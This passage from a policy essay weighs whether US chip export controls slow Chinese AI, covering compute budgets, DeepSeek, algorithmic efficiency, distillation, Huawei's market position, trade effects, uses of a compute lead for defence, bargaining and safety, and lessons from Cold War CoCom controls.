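Serving users can also leave a company with few chips for research. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 chips and an American rival has a million, and each needs 80,000 to serve its users. The Chinese company has 20,000 left for training and experiments and the American company has 920,000, so a tenfold difference in total chips becomes a 46-fold difference in chips for research. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while meeting demand consumed most of his own team's resources.

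Chinese companies can partly work around limited compute by publishing their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own chips. A bank in Frankfurt that runs Alibaba's Qwen model on its own Nvidia servers uses none of Alibaba's computing capacity. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports that Chinese open-weight models have gone from a negligible to a majority share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Limited compute has therefore not stopped Chinese models from gaining users abroad. But Alibaba earns little or nothing when others run its models, which makes it harder to fund new ones.

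### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that Chinese developers can manage with few chips. It trained V3, one of the best open models of its time, on only 2,048 H800 chips. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. The H800s it was trained on were nearly as good as H100s, and the first version of the controls allowed their sale to China. DeepSeek therefore showed how much a skilled team could do with a modest number of excellent chips. The chip count also covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier experiments DeepSeek used to work out how to train it.

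DeepSeek now seems to want far more compute. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 40 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The plan may take a long time to complete, because it would require half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

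The chip shortage may have encouraged DeepSeek and others to become more efficient. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on China that Chinese laboratories focus on getting more performance from limited compute, and that they lack capital as well as chips. A company with plenty of chips has less reason to spend months reducing its use of them. This is a drawback of the controls for the United States, although American companies can read DeepSeek's published methods and use them on many more chips.

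### The efficiency objection

If better methods cut the number of chips needed to train a model from 100,000 this year to 17,000 next year, a country with about a sixth of its rival's chips could train the same model one year later. If methods kept improving at that rate, even a large lead in chips would keep a country only a year or so ahead.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress (improvements in how developers train models) has accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. This is strong testimony because it is based on Anthropic's own training records, and because Anthropic supports chip controls and so has little reason to play down the importance of compute.

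*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. It uses 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on one scale of capability. It then estimates the effect of additional compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained models of different sizes by the same method within each generation. The paper attributes to better methods any improvement in the leading models that compute cannot explain. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold a year.

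At that rate, a tenfold difference in compute is worth:

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

If two countries both improve their methods sixfold a year and one keeps ten times as much compute as the other, the country with less compute reaches each level of capability 1.3 years later. With a fivefold difference, which is ChinaTalk's figure with all the leakage included, the lag is about 11 months. The lag persists as long as the difference in compute does, so it isn't the time needed to catch up.

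This calculation holds each country's compute constant. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the best models gained 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, and better methods accounted for about 0.3 of them. Most of the rest presumably came from larger training runs. A tenfold difference in compute is worth about 0.39 points. If both countries also increase their training compute at the historical rate, the follower would be behind by:

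0.39 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.7 years, or about eight months

That is surprisingly close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured. The match suggests that a compute shortage does make Chinese models weaker, as supporters of the controls say, but sets them back only by months, as critics say. It could easily be a coincidence, though, since nobody knows whether Chinese and American training runs have differed in compute by a factor of ten.

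### What the calculation assumes

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, depending mostly on which Llama generation they use. At the fourfold rate they get from Llama 2, a tenfold difference equals 1.7 years of improvement. At the 20-fold rate they get from Llama 3.1, it equals about nine months, but they trust that estimate less.

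Some improvements also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but 75% in one 100,000 times larger. A country restricted to smaller runs would benefit less from such a technique. With a tenfold difference in run size, the effect would probably be modest, but it would make the lag longer than the simple calculation implies.

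The most important assumption is that both countries get each new method at the same time. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on both research labour and research compute:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A laboratory with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress about 2.8 times (10^0.45) more slowly. If the rival's methods improved sixfold a year, the laboratory's would improve only about 1.9-fold. At that rate, it would need about 3.6 years, instead of 1.3, to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, and the rival would have moved further ahead by then. To match its rival's rate of progress, the laboratory would need about 6.6 times as much labour.

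Chinese laboratories can learn from published papers, open models and people who have worked elsewhere, so the real gap is probably much closer to 1.3 years than to 3.6. American companies could widen it by publishing less. It could also widen if AI does more of the research, because AI researchers need chips to run on, and a laboratory short of compute would then be short of researchers too.

Training a finished model may take fairly little compute, but finding out how to train it takes a great deal. This is how Kaplan can say that algorithms have dominated recent progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending also suggests that it doesn't think good algorithms can replace chips. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing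 by 4x per year*. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. Much of the increase pays for serving customers, so it doesn't measure research alone.

### Learning from American models

A developer can also narrow the gap through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The answers can include worked solutions to hard problems, so the weaker model learns from reasoning it could not have produced.

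Distillation takes very little compute. Suppose a Chinese company collects 10 million answers of 1,000 words each from an American model, or about 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it once on these answers would add about 0.1% to the compute used. The American company paid for all the experiments that made the answers good.

Feith calls distillation without permission "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and says that Chinese laboratories are doing it on a large scale. Developers in many countries also use distillation lawfully, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. Feith does not estimate in his testimony how much unauthorized distillation has improved Chinese models, so it is hard to say how many of the seven months Chinese companies would lose if they could no longer query American models.

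If Chinese models rely heavily on distillation, the small gap between public models is misleading evidence about how much compute matters. Chinese models would be good partly because American companies had used so much compute to build theirs. A Chinese company could not take the lead through distillation, nor could it copy a model that an American company used only internally. Distillation also does not ease the shortage of chips for serving users, because a copied model needs as much computing per answer as any other model of its size.

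### Whether the controls build up Chinese chipmakers

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually give China a chip industry that no longer needs the United States. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's less mature software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative. Those customers help Huawei improve its next generation of chips by providing revenue, reporting faults and adapting their programs to its hardware.

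Market shares support the first part of this argument. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia by April 2026 as the leading source of new AI compute in China, at least in advertised speed. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese brands provide about two-thirds of the country's stock of compute, excluding smuggled chips. In December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving more of their budgets to domestic chips.

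Chinese chipmakers can gain market share at home without producing more chips. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group that supports controls, argues that selling more American chips to China would therefore hardly hurt Huawei, which already cannot meet demand. It adds that Beijing would probably reserve some of the market for Chinese chips anyway, as Beijing has since done by restricting the H200.

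Huawei's rising prices are good evidence that demand for its chips already exceeds supply. Huawei could hardly charge $37,000 for a card with half the computing power of an H100 if its customers could freely buy the H100, and it can invest the extra profit in new designs and factories. The controls therefore probably strengthen Chinese chipmakers financially, although these companies can't yet use much of that money to make more chips.

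China also wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government published a national plan for integrated circuits in 2014 and *Made in China 2025*, its programme for advanced manufacturing, the following year. Huawei announced its Ascend processors in October 2018, seven months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. Feith points out that China has become a leader in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls on those industries. These examples show that Beijing would have supported chipmakers without the controls, but companies such as Alibaba might not have bought Chinese chips as quickly if they had been free to choose Nvidia's.

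Whether chip limits hold back Chinese AI depends largely on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. Limits on finished AI chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while limits on equipment and memory keep Huawei from meeting that demand. If Chinese companies learned to make enough memory and advanced dies, the customers they had gained because of the chip controls would become a serious advantage.

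China looks unlikely to increase its share of the world's AI compute before the end of the decade. According to Hart, the Chinese industry ministry is targeting 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment. If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 9.9 million H100s, roughly twice what Google owned at the end of 2025. The target would multiply China's official total by six in five years. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. China could beat its target, and world growth could slow, but on current trends China's share would shrink.

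### Effects on trade

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed study of how the controls affected trade. It uses monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. It compares exports of products that came under American controls with exports of other products and exports to other countries, before and after each of four rounds of restrictions.

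American chip exports to China fell by 21% as a result of the controls. This figure is a poor measure of AI compute because the trade categories include many ordinary chips, and Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so many never appear in American export figures. Taiwan was the only other economy whose exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China fell.

The controls had no clear effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment, but equipment exports from the other economies rose by an average of 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. European equipment exports to China rose by 139% and Japanese exports by 65%. The increase appeared about eight months after new controls and lasted until the end of the data.

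Bonnet and colleagues conclude that China bought more chipmaking machines from other suppliers when American rules tightened. Some of the increase may have been early buying, since the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023 and Chinese factories had reason to expect more. Either way, the machines are now in China and can make chips for many years.

The study also found that Chinese chip production grew during the period, and suggests that long-planned government support was the likely reason. Other research it cites found that affected Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less so. That supports the critics' warning, although most of these companies do not make AI chips. When an American supplier loses a Chinese customer to a Dutch or Japanese competitor, the restriction hurts the supplier but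 does little to slow China, so Bonnet and colleagues recommend coordinating controls with other countries.

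## What the United States could do with a lead in computing power

A lead in computing power is useful to a country if it meets three conditions. It must be large enough to let the country do something its rival can't do or can't prevent. It must last until that work is finished. And the country must be able to convert the extra chips into something it wants, such as better air defences or concessions in trade talks. A lead can meet these conditions for one purpose but not for another.

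This section assumes that the United States leads by several months in models and by much more in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the compute lead at 9 to 1 and considers it America's real advantage. He estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed gain is smaller than the compute gap because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, so a company would need about four times as many chips to double its speed.

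Running finished models is easier to scale up, since nine times as many chips can run nine times as many copies. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half a unit for research. If the United States uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

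Theft threatens the American lead in models more than the lead in compute. Parrack warns that China could erase a lead in models overnight by stealing one. But China would still have only its own chips to run the model on.

### Military systems

David Feith, who wants strict controls, told the Senate that AI-assisted precision warfare would give enormous advantages to the countries that master it. He cited two operations from 2025, Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of their war and Ukraine's attack on strategic aircraft with drones launched from deep inside Russia. Both show how much good intelligence and precise weapons can achieve, but they are weaker evidence for the value of a lead in computing power, because Ukraine did not need a national lead in AI chips to carry out its attack.

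Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that a better model does not produce drones by itself. Someone has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will use the drones. China is strong in several of these areas, so an American lead in models might produce fewer weapons than a smaller Chinese lead would.

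A lead in AI models can also disappear before it produces a weapon. Suppose American developers have a model in January 2027 that can design a much better missile interceptor, and Chinese developers have an equally good model twelve months later. If each country then takes five years to test, build and field the interceptor, the United States has it in January 2032 and China has it in January 2033. That one-year lead depends on everything else going equally well in both countries. If China takes only four years, both countries have the interceptor in January 2032.

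Even a one-year advantage may be small in practice. If the United States needs 1,000 interceptors and can build 250 a year, it will have a quarter of them when China builds its first. China might also start with a better design, because AI models will have improved by the time its engineers begin.

A twelve-month lead is more useful for improving weapons already in service than for developing new ones. If a drone can accept new software, the air force could install a better navigation program within weeks and benefit from it for most of the year. A country with nine times as many chips could also analyse far more satellite images, which requires no new weapon.

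### Finding and fixing software flaws

The same twelve-month lead is much more useful when the model is used to find flaws in software. If American agencies need one month to find flaws and prepare to use them, they have eleven months left to use them before China has an equally good model. They don't have to build a factory first, and extra chips let them search more code at once.

Spying through a software flaw conflicts with fixing it. American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so a repair that protects an American hospital also protects a Chinese ministry that installs it. An agency that wants to keep reading the ministry's files has to leave the hospital exposed, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime.

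The speed at which people can fix flaws is likely to limit defence. Suppose a model finds 10,000 serious flaws in January and software makers can fix 500 a month. By the following January they will have fixed 6,000, and China's new model will be able to find the other 4,000. More chips would only make the list of unfixed flaws longer. If the makers could fix 1,000 a month, they would finish in ten months, before China's model was ready. Their customers would still have to install the fixes, which can take much longer in a power station than on a phone.

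Parrack thinks the United States could use its lead in computing power to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields. That would help with tasks such as watching networks for intrusions. It would help less where defenders must protect thousands of systems and an attacker needs to get into only one.

Another argument, from late 2026, is that controls give the United States time to replace weakened encryption. If AI models find a faster way to break an encryption method, the first country to have it can read other countries' messages until they switch to a better method. Chip limits might delay China's discovery of the same attack while American companies and agencies switch.

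The United States could easily use its lead to replace encryption because the goal is clear, but twelve months may be too short. A web browser can switch with an ordinary update, while satellites, bank machines and industrial equipment may take years. If the full replacement takes five years, the owners of the most sensitive systems would have to go first. New encryption also would not protect messages that China has already recorded and could decrypt later. Chip limits are a less reliable defence here than against a large-scale search for software flaws, because an attack on encryption may depend on one mathematical idea that a researcher could find with few chips or learn from a leak.

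### Economic growth

Parrack points out that a country with nine times as much compute could run about nine times as many AI workers. However, its economy would not grow nine times as fast. Thousands of AI researchers might propose new drugs in a week, but doctors would still need years to test them on patients.

Economic gains from AI do not depend on China staying behind. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points to annual growth and the United States gets that boost a year earlier than it otherwise would. In an economy of about $30 trillion, output would be $600 billion higher at the end of the year, even if China got the same boost at the same time. That growth would come from American compute, so the economic case for restricting China needs another basis, such as keeping scarce chips for American buyers or helping American companies win customers.

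Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by contrast, told senators that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia could sell older chips to China and still meet both aims, as long as it can make enough chips for everyone. Huang benefits from such sales, but they would also pay for research and give Chinese programmers a reason to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

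Feith replies that chip sales in China are the wrong measure of success, and that Washington should also consider cloud services, models and applications around the world. If Alibaba buys $1 billion of Nvidia chips and uses them to take cloud customers in Indonesia from Amazon and Google, Nvidia gains but the United States as a whole may not. A company like Alibaba is clearly both a customer and a competitor, and the disagreement is partly about which it mainly is.

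Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that the controls have also cost Nvidia, ASML, Samsung and other companies hundreds of billions of dollars and left them with less to spend on research. He gives no calculation for that total. Nvidia probably loses less when it can sell all its chips elsewhere, as it nearly could in 2026. Triolo's argument is more convincing for American makers of chipmaking equipment, because their Chinese customers turned to Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

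### Bargaining with China

The United States could negotiate with China by offering it more access to computing power or threatening to cut that access off. The threat works only if losing access would hurt China, which is an argument for letting Chinese companies depend on American chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers a deal in which Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. Renting would give Washington more control than selling, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, while a chip already delivered to China keeps working. But Chinese companies could keep the models they had already trained, and Washington could carry out a threat to cut off access only once. Beijing is also aware of the danger of depending on American compute, and has limited purchases of the H200 partly for that reason.

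Rhodium Group compares this deal with strict enforcement, in which Washington closes the smuggling and rental routes and withdraws the H200 licences. For each policy, it estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies, assuming either weak or strong growth in China's own chip production. The last column converts the 2030 figures into a lead in time, using Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. This conversion is rough because that estimate is very uncertain.

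| Policy and Chinese chip production | American lead in 2027 | American lead in 2030 | 2030 lead as time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, weak production | 7 times | 5 times | 11 months |
| Deal, strong production | 7 times | 3 times | 7 months |
| Strict enforcement, weak production | 12 times | 17 times | 19 months |
| Strict enforcement, strong production | 12 times | 5 times | 11 months |

The United States has the same lead under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production as under a deal with weak Chinese production. So by 2030, China's ability to make chips could matter as much as American policy on selling and renting them. This supports Feith's view that chipmaking equipment may be the most important part of the controls. Chris McGuire, who also favours strict controls, says China could not keep its lithography machines running without service from ASML. If he is right, limits on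 servicing could make the lead last longer. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, also called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Huang seems to have kept his influence so far. President Trump called him twice during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A lead that depends on policies that change often is a poor basis for a negotiation that may take years.

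China also has leverage. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Feith says the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, although he thought the rule made sense. Triolo points to Chinese restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, which can quickly stop production at electric-car factories and would force Western countries to build new supply chains. A chip embargo usually takes longer to hurt than a shortage of the magnets car factories need, because Chinese laboratories can keep using their old chips. China may therefore be able to hold out longer in a short dispute.

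A deal would also require trust, which new restrictions tend to reduce. The two governments can still cooperate on some things while the controls remain. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But a hotline requires little of either side, and setting one up doesn't show that chip limits can persuade Beijing to accept limits on its own AI.

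The United States might also use a lead to influence countries other than China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that leading in AI would let democracies shape the rules and norms that govern it. That may be true in countries that rely on American cloud companies, but it is less likely where businesses already run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers.

### Time to make AI safer

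The United States could also use its lead to slow its own AI development. American developers would take longer to test and secure each new model, while chip controls kept Chinese developers from overtaking them. Chip controls play this role in Amodei's two essays from the autumn of 2026.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI's growing ability to help build its successors has made progress much faster since the summer. He proposes that companies admit independent evaluators, and that democracies coordinate to limit the pace of development and try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

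According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the September essay also argues that Washington should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei had called for the same ban on sales in a July position paper for Anthropic. The November essay calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

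Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This holds if Chinese developers keep working at the same speed. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, the average gap that Epoch AI measured, and American developers slow to half the Chinese speed. China catches up after 14 months, during which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress and gain seven months for safety work. The more they slow down, the sooner they use up the lead, but the total time gained is still seven months.

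Seven months is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Strict enforcement might provide enough time, since the largest lead in the table is about 19 months. A deal that gave China more compute probably would not provide enough. American developers could gain more time if their slowdown also slowed China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it would, because Chinese companies would be learning from less capable American models.

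Parrack proposes a way for American companies to slow down without losing their lead. If an American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival, it can match the rival's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for other work, including safety and security. It would stay seven months ahead and could keep to the slower pace for as long as it had more chips. This would work only if all the major American companies held back, since any of them could gain customers by going faster. It also assumes that China could not steal the results. Parrack adds that working more carefully might cause little extra delay, because failed training runs and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

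Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks this is far too little time in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than any American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

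How useful the lead is for safety therefore depends mainly on how hard the safety problem is. A compute lead might give developers enough time if they need one more year to solve it, but if they need ten, even the 17-fold lead in the table is too small, and its main value would be to help bring about an agreement with China.

It is difficult to ask China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to chips. China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This commercial interest gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss Amodei's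 argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some Chinese developers have the same suspicion. After DeepSeek released a model in September, one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI cheaply to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was writing for himself, but his post suggests that when the United States openly tries to stay ahead, it gives at least some Chinese researchers another reason to work harder.

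### Whether a decisive lead would make conflict more likely

The uses above assume that China will eventually catch up. Some people think it might not, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. If models could build their successors without human help, a country a few months ahead might extend its lead with every generation. Rhodium Group says models cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. It says Huang regards self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. If he is right, a short lead will not become decisive, and Washington has less reason to give up much to protect one.

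Triolo argues that belief in a decisive lead is dangerous even if the belief is wrong. Chinese leaders who thought American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage might attack the companies' data centres with hackers or weapons. They might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Bauschard similarly says that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

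Suppose Chinese leaders expect to lose 100 units of whatever they value if the United States gains a decisive lead, and 60 if they go to war. If a war has a 50% chance of preventing that lead, their expected loss from fighting is 60 plus half of 100, or 110, so they are better off waiting. If the chance is 70%, the expected loss falls to 90 and they are better off attacking. But if the United States could convince them that they would lose only 50 from its lead, waiting would again be the better choice. Credible promises could therefore reduce the danger of war without the United States giving up its lead.

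A war over Taiwan would be a slow way for China to close the gap in computing power. It would cut off most new advanced chips, but the United States would keep its much larger existing stock, and China would have to catch up with chips it made at home. That would take years, which would be too long if Chinese leaders thought the Americans were months from success. Cyberattacks on data centres are cheaper and easier to deny, so they seem a more likely response. Triolo wrote in 2025 that Chinese officials knew about the American debate but had probably not thought through its implications. He did not report any plans to attack.

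Triolo wants to reduce the danger through direct talks about advanced AI, and he suggests easing some controls, such as those on chips for running finished models, to build confidence. He also argues that the controls target civilian companies with little or no connection to China's military. This claim is harder to accept now that purchasing records show a military-linked university buying H200s, although the records don't show that China's leading AI companies do military work. Supporters of strict controls could add that a Chinese lead would also be dangerous because the United States would then have the incentive to attack.

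### CoCom and the Soviet Union

Feith reminded senators that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted much more than rockets through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, eventually 17 countries including Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology, which included computers, telecommunications and metalworking machinery. CoCom began work in 1949 under an informal agreement and disbanded in 1994.

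Some important technology got through. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. Smugglers also used front companies, as they do now. In 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that a German dealer was sending to the Soviet Union through South Africa.

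*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 paper by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, cites a study by Philip Hanson, which concluded that the CoCom embargo "probably" helped delay Soviet military technology. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort and so had an interest in finding that it worked, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

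Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's own failings were perhaps more important than the embargo. Soviet factories often could not make good use of foreign technology or spread it to other industries. The Soviet Union also chose to copy American chips, which kept it behind because the originals improved so quickly. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and a copy takes five years to produce, the copy will have about a sixth as many transistors as the newest original. Similarly, the first Soviet computers compatible with IBM's System/360 appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling that system's successor.

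The two authors draw three lessons for the controls on China:

- Control lists grow. CoCom's did, and the longer list was harder to enforce and gave members more reasons to break the rules. The US chip controls began with China and a few kinds of product, and by November 2026 they required licences for shipments to Malaysia and Brazil.
- Restricted technology gets through. The Soviet Union used smuggling, spies and third countries, and China is better at both obtaining foreign technology and using it.
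- Controls strain alliances. CoCom's members shared a fear of the Soviet Union and still quarrelled, especially when Washington applied its own rules to their companies. America's partners in Europe and East Asia now have more trade with China to lose than the United States does.

Lind and Mastanduno's advice on allies conflicts with Feith's. Feith supports a bill that would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and, if they refused, apply US law to their products. Lind and Mastanduno warn that this kind of pressure caused political crises during the Cold War. Both views could be right, since Dutch and Japanese machines would weaken the controls and pressuring the two countries could damage the alliance.

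Lind and Mastanduno also note that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for decades even though its technology lagged. Likewise, an American lead in chips would not remove China's missiles or nuclear weapons.

China differs from the Soviet Union in several ways, most of which make the controls look less promising. Chinese companies absorb foreign technology quickly and sell competitive products of their own, which few Soviet manufacturers could do. China is also far more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union was, so it can retaliate more effectively and offer other countries more for their cooperation.

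But leakage of AI chips is less damaging than leakage was under CoCom, because each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. A few milling machines could shape propellers for many submarines, while a company that wants the computing power of 100,000 H100s has to smuggle 100,000 of them.
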